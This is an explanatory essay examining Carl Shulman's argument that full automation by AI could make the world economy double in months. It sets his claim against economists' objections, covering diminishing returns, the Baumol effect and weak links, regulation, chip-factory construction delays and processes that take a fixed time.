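# Carl Shulman on Why Economists Discount AI-Driven Explosive Growth

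## What does Shulman predict, and why does replacing human labour matter so much?

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who has thought for about twenty years about what would happen to the economy if machines could do all the work that people do. He studied philosophy and then law, not economics. He set out his view at length in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast episode released on 27 June 2024. The host, Rob Wiblin, put a long list of objections to him, including many that economists raise, and Shulman explained why he thinks most economists dismiss very fast growth too quickly. Some of his figures, including those from chip makers' accounts, date from 2022 and 2023, so they show orders of magnitude rather than current prices.

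Shulman argues that if AI and robots can do every job that humans can do, at lower cost ("full automation"), world output could double in well under a year and keep doubling at about that pace until natural resources run short. Wiblin summed this up as a doubling "every couple of months or something like that", and Shulman thought energy supply could double in one month. When Wiblin asked how likely it is that such a transition happens, or clearly begins, within 20 years, Shulman answered "more likely than not". The growth rate assumes full automation, while the probability includes his view that the necessary AI will arrive in time, so someone could accept what he says about growth and still think his date far too early.

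The natural limits make this a burst of growth rather than a permanent rate. By Shulman's round figures, humanity uses about 10¹³ watts, while about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would increase energy use a thousandfold, which is ten doublings. At one doubling every two months, that would take 20 months.

Shulman takes his threshold for explosive growth from Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in economic output of at least 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review that Shulman recommends, add that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count. At 30% a year, output doubles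 in about 2.6 years, compared with about 20 years at 3.5%, which is slightly faster than the world economy grows now. Doubling every six months means growth of 300% a year, and doubling every two months multiplies output 64-fold in a year. Shulman's own forecast is therefore far above the threshold, and evidence can support explosive growth without supporting a doubling in months.

### Why more machines do not produce fast growth today

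Economists usually describe growth with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A simple version has capital (machines, factories, buildings), labour and technology. Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that investment can increase it. People save part of each year's output and turn it into new machines. Labour is harder to increase, because the human population grows by about 1% a year and spending more on factories does little to change that rate in the short run.

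If the number of machines grows while the workforce stays the same size, each new machine helps a lot at first. Eventually, in Davidson's illustration, the workers are fully occupied with the machines they already have, and another one adds very little. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of one input adds less output when the other inputs stay the same. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula in which output depends on labour to the power 0.7 and capital to the power 0.3. In that formula, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. Doubling it again raises output by another 23%, but takes twice as many new machines as the first time.

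Meanwhile, the cost of wear and tear grows in step with the number of machines. Eventually all new investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and capital accumulation stops driving growth. From then on, output grows only as fast as the workforce and technology allow. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that technology that makes workers more productive has contributed about 2% a year to growth in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

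Under full automation, factories can build the workforce as well as the machines. Doubling the machines then means doubling the workers too, so in the formula with powers of 0.7 and 0.3, output doubles instead of rising by 23%. Factories can make more of every input except natural resources, so a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra capital can produce.

Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as Y = AK + BL, where Y is output, K is capital, L is human labour, and A and B measure how productive capital and labour are. Because the two terms are added, machines can produce without any human help, and A becomes "how many machines a machine can build per year". L barely changes while K keeps growing, so machines soon account for nearly all output, and growth settles at the saving rate times A, minus depreciation. This growth requires no new inventions. If A also rises, growth speeds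 up. For example, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

Shulman expects AI to raise growth both by speeding up innovation and by removing the limit that human labour places on physical industry. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough for a dramatic acceleration, but automating research alone may not be. Their results suggest that the limit on industry matters more.

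### How long would the machines take to copy themselves?

If machines can build more machines, the economy doubles its output each time it copies itself. Shulman calls this the duplication argument. It requires a great deal of AI that is about as good as the best human professionals, but not AI that is much cleverer than them. He estimates the copying time from payback times, which measure how long a machine must run to produce as much money or energy as went into making it.

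Shulman gives the example of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000. He thinks its computing power is close to that of a human brain. A skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours. If the chip had software as good as a skilled professional and ran day and night, it could work those 300 hours in under two weeks.

There are two reasons to be careful with this number. Nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu take a best guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives a cost of about $15,000 per human-equivalent AI worker, and they calculate that 30% growth would then need a saving rate of only about 20%. A higher estimate, 10¹⁶, makes each AI worker ten times as expensive. Their formula would then require the economy to invest everything it produced, and they say that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current hardware prices.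 (They also expect those prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight.)

The other reason is that skilled work is priced at $100 an hour while it is scarce. Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time to plummet relative to the price of a piece of toast. The chip would then earn less per hour and take longer to earn back its price. He allows for chip prices rising during a rushed expansion, and thinks the gap between chip prices and wages is wide enough to absorb the increase. Still, the 300-hour figure shows only that the first investors would make enormous profits, not that industry could physically copy itself in that time.

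Shulman says an industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and could, with good enough software, replace several factory workers. With the improvements he expects from a much larger industry, he estimates that a robot would pay for itself in well under a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates six weeks for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour.

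Energy payback avoids the problem of changing prices because it compares the energy a solar panel yields with the energy used to make it. Shulman says the leading panels already recover that energy in under a year, and thin-film panels in equatorial deserts in about two-thirds of a year. He notes that these figures spread the energy used to build the panel factory over many years of production, while an economy doubling its panels next year would need that energy up front. His one-month figure for energy assumes roughly another tenfold improvement. He thinks this is reasonable because the price of panels fell from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, but it is an extrapolation and doesn't follow from the duplication argument.

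Finally, among living things, cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a doubling time of under 48 hours for plants in the duckweed family. These organisms prove that solar-powered machinery can copy itself in days without breaking any law of physics, but they are poor evidence about how soon engineers could match them. Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms breed more slowly. Shulman agreed that the trend is real, but attributed much of it to scarce food and to the years that humans spend learning. Farm chickens with unlimited feed become massive in six weeks, and a trained AI can be copied whole, so the copies don't need years of learning.

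### What the growth rate depends on

A small calculation shows how much work the payback times have to do. The numbers are illustrative and are not Shulman's. In an economy where machines do all the labour,

growth = investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Suppose that capital has replaced every human worker, that people invest 20% of output, that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of it wears out each year. Each unit of capital then produces 0.4 units of output a year. Investment adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5%, so the economy grows by 3%, no faster than today's economy.

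| Share of output invested | Capital stock, in years of output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.57 | 30% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 30% |
| 87.5% | 2.5 | 30% |

Replacing labour stops the returns to capital from falling, but it does not make them high. Explosive growth also requires cheap, productive capital or very high saving, preferably both. Depreciation also matters. If 30% of the capital wore out each year, which is plausible for an economy full of computer chips, even an economy investing 50% of its output could have a capital stock worth only about 0.83 years of output.

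Shulman's benchmarks give payback times for chips, robots and solar panels, but an economy also needs buildings, power lines, mines and roads, and its growth rate depends on the average across all of these. To estimate that rate, Binder took the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He added the robots and chips that would replace the workers, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand without new technology. In his model, output doubles about once a year if the machine economy reinvests everything, and about every 20 months if it reinvests half. Construction delays lengthen the one-year doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

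A 20-month doubling is growth of about 50% a year, which is well above the threshold. It is still several times slower than a doubling every couple of months, and reaching that rate would require faster technology. Binder's result also depends on what the economy makes. In the illustrative economy above, even 100% investment would give growth of only 35%. Binder's economy grows faster probably because it produces machinery, materials and energy and leaves out most of what households buy. He counts physical output, not GDP, and he expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years because so few robots exist at the start.

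Shulman expects short payback times and high saving. He imagines AIs with the skills of the world's best engineers improving every stage of production, and firms choosing designs that they can build quickly over designs that last, though capital that wears out sooner raises depreciation. He also expects people to save more when returns are higher. At a real interest rate of 2%, many people would rather spend their money now, but at 100% many would save, and the savers would soon have far more to reinvest.

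Economic theory only partly supports his point about saving. Trammell and Korinek say that the saving rate may go up or down as interest rates rise. Income would shift towards owners of capital, who tend to save more than wage earners, but in some models retired people own most of the capital and spend it. They show that, on the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration if machines keep improving. There are also practical reasons to expect high saving. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have saved 40% of output, and Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make for fear of falling behind their rivals. About four-fifths of US output now goes to consumption, which makes sense while there are no spare workers to staff more factories. High saving looks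 like the easier half of Shulman's case to believe, as it is harder to estimate how long the whole industrial system would take to copy itself.

### Economists and their own models

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that the vast majority of economists give "extremely low probability" to growth rising even as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, although most of their models imply explosive growth once AI can replace workers. His claim about the models is well supported. Davidson found that a wide range of them predict explosive growth if capital can substitute well enough for labour, and Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion. Despite these findings and their own calculations, Erdil and Besiroglu remain uncertain, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

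Recent evidence also supports his description of economists. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, among others, to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist forecast US growth of 3.5% a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was specified. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will come.

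The survey does not show that economists are contradicting their models, however, because its fastest scenario describes AI that is better than people at most tasks, while Shulman's condition covers all tasks. The scenario also specifies only what AI can do, not how widely firms would use it. The National Bureau of Economic Research essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* does consider machines that can perform every task a human can. It calls an acceleration of growth "distinctly possible", but predicts that it will be held back by "weak links", the essential tasks that remain slow while everything else speeds up.

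## Would diminishing returns or slow-growing sectors hold growth down?

Even without weak links, more AI might add less and less to output if intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Wiblin suggests that a mind far beyond the human level might achieve little more than a clever person, because so many events in the world are chaotic. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman concedes this for weather forecasting. Each further day of accurate local forecasts takes exponentially more computing power, and he guesses that even an economy a trillion times larger would extend those forecasts by only about a week.

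He replies that the duplication argument doesn't depend on such minds. Japan has a much larger economy than Singapore because it has many more people, not because they are cleverer. He does expect some gain from AI that is more capable than the best human professionals. He finds it plausible that AI could be worth 4 to 16 times as much as a typical worker with a graduate degree, though not 10,000 times.

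That is a good answer for copying. But Shulman's fastest doubling times also depend on research, because they assume better technology, such as solar panels that take about a tenth as long to generate the energy used to make them.

### Do ideas run out?

Research also has diminishing returns, because the easier discoveries tend to come first. Shulman has heard people say that a billion times as many scientists might raise growth from 4% to 6%.

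The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify this effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the existing stock of ideas. Each time the stock doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research effort. A human research workforce cannot expand like that for long.

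Under full automation, the economy can buy more research as it grows. If output doubles every year and a fixed share of it goes to research, the stock of ideas doubles about every three years in Jones and Tonetti's formula. Ideas grow more slowly than output, but they still make the machines more productive, so the machines copy themselves sooner. Diminishing returns to research therefore slow the acceleration without stopping it.

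This conclusion depends on AI doing all the work in both factories and laboratories. Aghion, Jones and Jones gave that condition for explosive growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Jones and Tonetti list Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) among later work that points to the same possibility. If people still have to do part of the research, that part can slow down the rest. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

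Full automation rules out that delay, but some experiments could still take a long time. Shulman accepts that waiting for results could limit growth. He expects simulations and many parallel experiments to get around most of this limit, and he has not found a good example of a process that would stop fast growth.

### The Baumol effect

Shulman thinks the biggest objections from economists are versions of the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and so limit the growth of the whole economy. Agriculture, his example of a sector with fast productivity growth, once made up the overwhelming majority of the economy. Then farms became vastly more productive and food became cheap, but people did not want to eat a hundred times as much. They spent the money on other things, including education and health care, where productivity has grown slowly.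 Farming is now such a small part of the economy that doubling its productivity again would barely change total output. AI might do the same to half of today's economy, and the other half would then limit overall growth.

Many candidates for the slow half of the economy are jobs such as management, marketing or entrepreneurship. Shulman answers that people do these jobs, so AI that can do every human job can do them too. His argument assumes such AI, so calling these jobs bottlenecks ignores that assumption.

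He also points out that the economy is now hundreds of times richer than before the Industrial Revolution, despite the Baumol effect in agriculture. This is a fair reply to the claim that slow sectors would keep output near its present level. It is weaker evidence about how fast output could grow, because that growth took about two centuries.

In his third reply, Shulman imagines that AI cannot improve some sector that makes up 1% of the economy, while everything else grows a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. By the time the slow sector accounts for 99% of spending, he says, people's total consumption must have risen "a hundredfold or more". The exception would be if people cared very little about the things that AI makes abundant. As an example, he describes a society that values only time with the original *Mona Lisa*. Its members would not give up an hour with the painting for a planet-sized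 palace and their own film industry, so AI could do almost nothing to make them better off.

### How much do weak links cost?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task or good can replace another, and so how far an abundance of one makes up for a scarcity of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so a shortage of one keeps output finite even if everything else is unlimited. The lower σ is, the more tightly the scarce tasks limit output.

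Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 in their draft of 29 March 2026. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US output, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI taking over cognitive work worth a third of output. They put the gain at 18%, although their formula gives 19%.

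Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in January 2026, but the newer version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July. Jones's article in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* seems to use 0.2 too. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones calculates there that replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of all inputs, would raise output by 19%, which is the result the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

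The evidence for a low σ comes mainly from studies of how firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of such studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates also include the effect of firms automating more tasks, which σ excludes. But the studies measure responses to fairly ordinary changes in wages and prices. Nobody has observed what happens when most goods become thousands of times more abundant, and σ might change under those conditions.

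In the same formula, the numbers behind Shulman's hundredfold claim fit σ = 0.5 almost exactly. If the slow 1% of the economy stays the same size while everything else grows 10,000-fold, the slow part's share of spending rises to 99% and output rises about a hundredfold. At σ = 0.3, the same shift in spending occurs when everything else has grown only about fiftyfold and output only about sevenfold. So a large change in spending shares does not by itself imply a hundredfold gain in output.

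The calculation so far assumes that nobody moves into the slow sector. But if that sector employs people, workers whom machines replace elsewhere can move there. Suppose machines take over 99% of the tasks in an economy where labour did them all. If all the workers move to the last 1%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much labour, and the gain from automation is a hundred times larger.

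| σ | Gain if the last 1% cannot expand | Gain if all workers move into the last 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 7-fold | 720-fold |
| 0.2 | 3-fold | 320-fold |

The *Mona Lisa* belongs in the middle column, since no number of extra workers can produce a second original. Nursing and teaching belong nearer the right-hand column if former accountants and drivers can learn to do them well. Shulman's hundredfold figure is therefore probably too low for most of the services that people propose as bottlenecks, even with a σ that favours his critics.

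Shulman also relies on Erdil and Besiroglu, who tried different values for the share of the economy that AI can automate and for how easily its products replace other goods. He says that only rather implausible values kept total output from rising by some orders of magnitude. The arithmetic behind the right-hand column gives an idea of such values. At σ = 0.3, people would have to remain indispensable in about 4% of tasks to limit the eventual gain to a hundredfold, and in about 20% to limit it to tenfold. A fifth of all tasks would be a lot to exempt from AI that can do every human job, but not if AI never became able to do physical work.

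All these figures limit how high output can go, not how quickly it gets there. A sevenfold rise takes seven and a half years at 30% a year. Spread over 40 years, the same rise is only 5% a year. Once the gain is complete, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Someone could therefore believe in a permanent weak link and still expect a period of explosive growth. To argue for slow growth, they would also have to claim that machines will take over the other tasks slowly.

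### Automation in the past

Jones and Tonetti estimate that speed from historical data. They study total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more capital and labour do not explain. In the US private business sector, TFP grew by an average of 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that over that time machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

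Growth continued because firms kept giving machines new tasks, not just because the machines improved. As a machine's work becomes cheaper, it makes up a smaller share of costs, so further improvements to it matter less. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about 81% in 2023. They estimate that at least 87% of later TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks.

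The exact figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated when firms automated each task by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines were doing them at different dates. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls to only 0.1 points a year. The lost share of growth also depends on σ. It is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, and a loss of more than 100% would mean that TFP had fallen.

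If the finding is roughly right, it is a reason not to expect much growth from AI that excels at only a few tasks. But it would also mean that past growth came mainly from machines spreading into new tasks, and AI that could learn any job would spread faster than any earlier machine.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and part of the extra output funds more research. They assume that the population grows by 1% a year, that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, and that the economy always invests 20% of output in capital. The fixed investment rate is less favourable to fast growth than Shulman's assumption, since he expects saving to rise with returns.

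The strength of this feedback depends heavily on weak links. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ, which is approximately

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial output growth.

The automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth explodes when Φ is above 1. A lower σ makes Φ smaller.

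In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Machines initially take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which, with output growth of 3%, puts Φ at about 1. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. Jones and Tonetti also vary the endpoint, so that machines either take over every task, approach that point without reaching it, or never take over the last 3%. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth explodes if machines take over every task, but only in the distant future.

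The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing, which would be a break with the past. The initial automation rate is about 4%, and Φ is about 2. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's newer slides, dated 1 May 2026 and also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show growth climbing higher in this scenario, to 13%, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

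These results are consistent with what Shulman says would happen under full automation. When machines do every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends only on capital that keeps improving, and growth explodes. In their faster simulation, growth must pass 30% a year at some point between 2040 and 2060 if no task is reserved for people. Weak links delay full automation, which matters a great deal for Shulman's view that the transition will probably have begun within 20 years, but much less for the growth rate he expects afterwards.

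### Is history a good guide to the last tasks?

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, and thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. On this view, past automation was slow because engineers had to design a machine for each task, while AI can apply what it learns from one task to the next. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they contain little trace of such a change. However, Bayesian Investor's blog post offers a forecast about robots but no rival model.

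In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says the model leaves out inventors' strong financial incentive to work on bottlenecks. The model instead assumes that every new idea comes from the same general stock and improves machines across all tasks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, to the human workers in each task. This would directly relieve the shortage of human labour, which improves slowly.

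Both suggestions seem right, within limits. The first corrects a real omission and would probably shorten the wait. The second helps only with tasks that digital workers can do, so its effect still depends on how soon AI can do the hardest ones. Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building models with them, and does not estimate how much faster growth would be.

New products could also hold growth down. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. In many growth models new products raise output, but where every task is essential, adding a task to the list can lower it. Philip Trammell, who wrote the review with Korinek, has pointed out that new goods can make even full automation's effect on measured GDP growth ambiguous. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing the quantities of goods that exist in both periods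 and weighting each by its share of spending. A product that did not exist last year has no growth rate. If people keep moving their spending to the newest products, the rapid growth of older ones could count for less and less. Energy use and the number of machines could then double every few months while GDP grew by less than 30% a year.

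## Would regulation, physical production or a preference for human workers hold growth down?

Even if machines could do all the work, governments might not let them. A law can create a weak link where the technology would not. If a country lets only people run hospitals or approve building plans, those tasks stay slow however capable the machines become.

### Housing, nuclear power and the permissive country

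In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin points out that growth on Shulman's scale could mean building thousands of nuclear power plants every couple of months, while the world now struggles to build a dozen a year. Shulman agrees that rules do real damage. In New York and San Francisco, limits on building have pushed housing prices to several times construction costs. Safety rules made nuclear power too expensive to compete in most countries, although he says it is much safer than fossil fuels. He gives genetically modified crops as another example.

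He answers that these technologies offered governments far less than a robot economy would. France gets much of its electricity cheaply from nuclear plants, but it could not supply the whole world, so a country that refused nuclear power missed out only on cleaner air and somewhat cheaper electricity. Refusing a robot economy might mean giving up incomes of a million dollars or more per person.

One permissive country could also capture most of the gain. Shulman's example is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering investors a favourable environment. If the United States forbade the new factories but allowing them could raise the Emirates' income a hundredfold, he thinks the Emirates would allow them. The machines could then spread to trading partners, the oceans and space, and stricter countries might change their rules after seeing the results.

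How long this takes depends on how fast the permissive country grows. Suppose it starts with 0.5% of world output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else grows by 3%. World growth then passes 30% after about seven years. If the country instead doubles its output every two months, world growth passes 30% in the first year.

A weakness of this example is that the country would need chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most powerful ones. Shulman himself says that Dutch cooperation is very important to American export controls. A few governments could therefore deny a permissive country equipment at the start, when it would depend most on imports. His argument works well if national rules vary, but less well if the countries that make the equipment jointly refuse to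 supply it.

Military rivalry makes it harder for countries to jointly refuse to automate. Shulman says no country lost the Cold War by building too few nuclear power plants, but the major powers all built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. He thinks an automated economy would create some of the same pressure as those weapons did. An industry that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, so a rival that started a year late could be helpless.

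### Could the great powers agree to slow down?

Wiblin suggests that people who suddenly became ten or a hundred times richer would want more safety, and that better monitoring would help countries enforce an agreement. Shulman accepts much of this. He says that if growth ran at full speed, politics would be absurdly slow by comparison, as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office because the next election had not yet arrived. He has "reasonable hope" that countries would not go at the maximum speed, and says that an agreement among the great powers could slow growth significantly. He is happy to debate whether the chance of such a slowdown is 10% or 90%, but he objects to people treating local opposition to new housing as enough to settle the question.

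This is a large concession about doubling in months, but a smaller one about explosive growth. He says even an enthusiast might accept a slower pace of one doubling a year, but that is 100% annual growth, more than three times the 30% threshold. An agreement to keep growth below the threshold would have to make each doubling take more than 2.6 years, and to last even though every member could gain by cheating.

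Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth. They note that training advanced AI takes so much computing power that governments could monitor it for some time. But they cite estimates that, in computer vision, better software halves the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance. They expect something like nuclear arms control, where countries coordinate but have not stopped proliferation. They also point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and England repealed the bans by the 1840s.

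England's failure is weak evidence about whether rivals could agree to hold back together, because England wanted to keep the machines for itself and used them freely at home. Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, and it has kept the weapons in the hands of a few states. But a few large economies would be enough to produce explosive growth in world output. It therefore seems fair to call a block lasting many decades "unlikely", though a delay of several years is much easier to imagine.

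### Why chip factories expand slowly

Even with permission to build, chip factories take years, which Shulman explains mainly by risk and scarce skills. A factory costs a great deal up front, and a firm that builds too many during a boom can go bankrupt in the bust, as many of TSMC's competitors did. New engineers take time to recruit and train, and firing them is painful if demand falls.

He thinks both limits would ease under full automation. Enormous returns would make the investment look safe, and firms could copy a trained AI engineer instead of training another person. People would do physical work under the AI's direction until there were enough robots. Suppliers that now close at night could run around the clock.

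Chip makers do seem to worry about the risk. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he was "very nervous" about AI demand because the company had to invest $52–56 billion that year, and a careless decision would be a "big disaster". He had checked the finances of the cloud companies behind the demand, and one told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. By July the company had raised the budget to $60–64 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

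Money and skills are only part of the explanation. On the July call, Wei said that developing a new chip technology, building the factories and reaching full production takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Much of that time goes into development, which a copy of an existing factory would not need. But even with an existing design, production takes time to start. The building for TSMC's second Arizona factory was complete by January 2026, but the company expected high-volume production only in the second half of 2027, even after bringing the date forward for its customers.

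Delays like these slow growth because the factories opening today are the ones that a smaller economy paid for some years ago. Suppose an economy would grow at rate r if every investment started producing at once. If every investment instead takes T years to start producing, growth falls to g, where

g × e^(gT) = r.

Both rates are continuously compounded, and the formula ignores wear. It gives these illustrative doubling times:

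| No delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 months | 19 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 37 months |

Growth counts as explosive if the economy doubles in about 32 months or less. An economy that would otherwise double every two months would still double well within that time even if everything took five years to build. With the same delay, an economy that would otherwise double every year, as in Binder's model with full reinvestment, would grow too slowly to qualify. Five years is too pessimistic as an average, because a chip factory is an extreme case and AI engineers would presumably find ways to build faster. But the economy could double every couple of months, as Shulman describes, only if firms could build most of the industrial system, including the chip factories, within months.

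Erdil and Besiroglu think it "unlikely" that slow investment or scarce land and energy would block explosive growth. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in some years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling the 15% rate is not far-fetched if AI helps with the building. They also estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly a hundredfold expansion even if the economy never used land more efficiently.

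### A prediction about TSMC, and firms that grow by half each year

Shulman said in the interview that TSMC had put AI chips at 6% of its revenue in 2023 and expected their share to reach the teens within five years. He expected a larger share, and later figures can test his prediction.

TrendForce reported that the share reached the mid-teens in 2024, after AI revenue had tripled in a year. TSMC put it in the high teens for 2025. The company had therefore reached its five-year forecast in one year. *TSMC's AI Accelerator Revenue Set to Skyrocket* quotes Wei as saying in early 2025 that TSMC "now" defined the category as certain data-centre chips, so the 6% may not be exactly comparable. Any difference in definition is unlikely to explain much of such a large rise.

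TSMC has also kept raising its forecasts. In October 2025 it expected AI revenue to grow by around 45% a year through 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Unfazed by NVIDIA GPU Curbs in China* (2025). Three months later, it forecast annual growth in the mid-to-high 50s percent for 2024 to 2029, compared with about 25% for total revenue. At those rates, AI chips would make up roughly 45% of TSMC's revenue by 2029. Their share in the last full year was still in the teens, so Shulman has not strictly been proved right yet, but he was right that TSMC was underestimating demand.

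TSMC also expects its total revenue to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2026. Shulman cites similar growth at companies such as Tesla and Amazon as evidence that physical industry can expand quickly. He says they have grown by 30% or even 50% a year while hiring and training people and building factories or warehouses. Wiblin objects that a growing firm draws trained people and equipment from the rest of the economy, which the whole economy cannot do. Shulman replies that AI skills can be copied, so only physical machines could be a bottleneck. And Tesla became such a large buyer of its type of battery that its suppliers had to make more instead of diverting existing stock.

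The reply is only partly convincing. Tesla shows that one supply chain can grow very fast, but its suppliers could still buy steel, tools and electricity from a much larger economy. Some of TSMC's growth also comes from diverting equipment from an older process to make more advanced chips. Binder's calculation is a better answer to Wiblin because it covers all the industries at once.

### Processes that take a fixed time

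Some steps take a fixed amount of time, however many machines work on them. Shulman names this as the exception that could matter, and gives the old example that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. He thinks there would be a real limit if something like copying a factory required a step that nobody could shorten or replace, such as growing a crystal for a certain number of days. Wiblin suggests using another material or growing more crystals at once.

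Growing more at once raises output but does not remove the wait. By the same formula, if every investment took an extra month, a two-month doubling time would lengthen to about 2.6 months, while a doubling time of a year or more would barely change. Only steps that last many months or years could bring growth down to the threshold.

Shulman would accept an experiment that has to follow human brain development for 80 years as a real limit on the speed of research. But he thinks scientists could often avoid the wait by studying people who are already older or growing tissue in a laboratory. He gives AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an early example of computation replacing slow laboratory work.

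Shulman knows of no process that would stop fast growth, but his own account of population growth is a reason not to rely too much on that. Human reproduction can increase the population by at most about 4% a year. The population could easily keep up when technology took a thousand years to double, so this rate became a limit only once technology doubled every few decades. Other limits could likewise go unnoticed until the economy grew fast enough to reach them.

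The economist Matt Clancy thinks there are many such limits. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), he and Besiroglu debated AI that can do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow, diseases need time to progress before a drug trial can show results, and engineers have to build rockets, some of which blow up. An AI learning a job that nobody has written down might have to learn as slowly as a human apprentice. Some effort would also cancel out, for example if rival advertisers or political parties used AI against each other. Clancy does not think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth. But different sectors would face different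 ones, and the Baumol effect would shrink the share of GDP that came from the sectors that avoided them.

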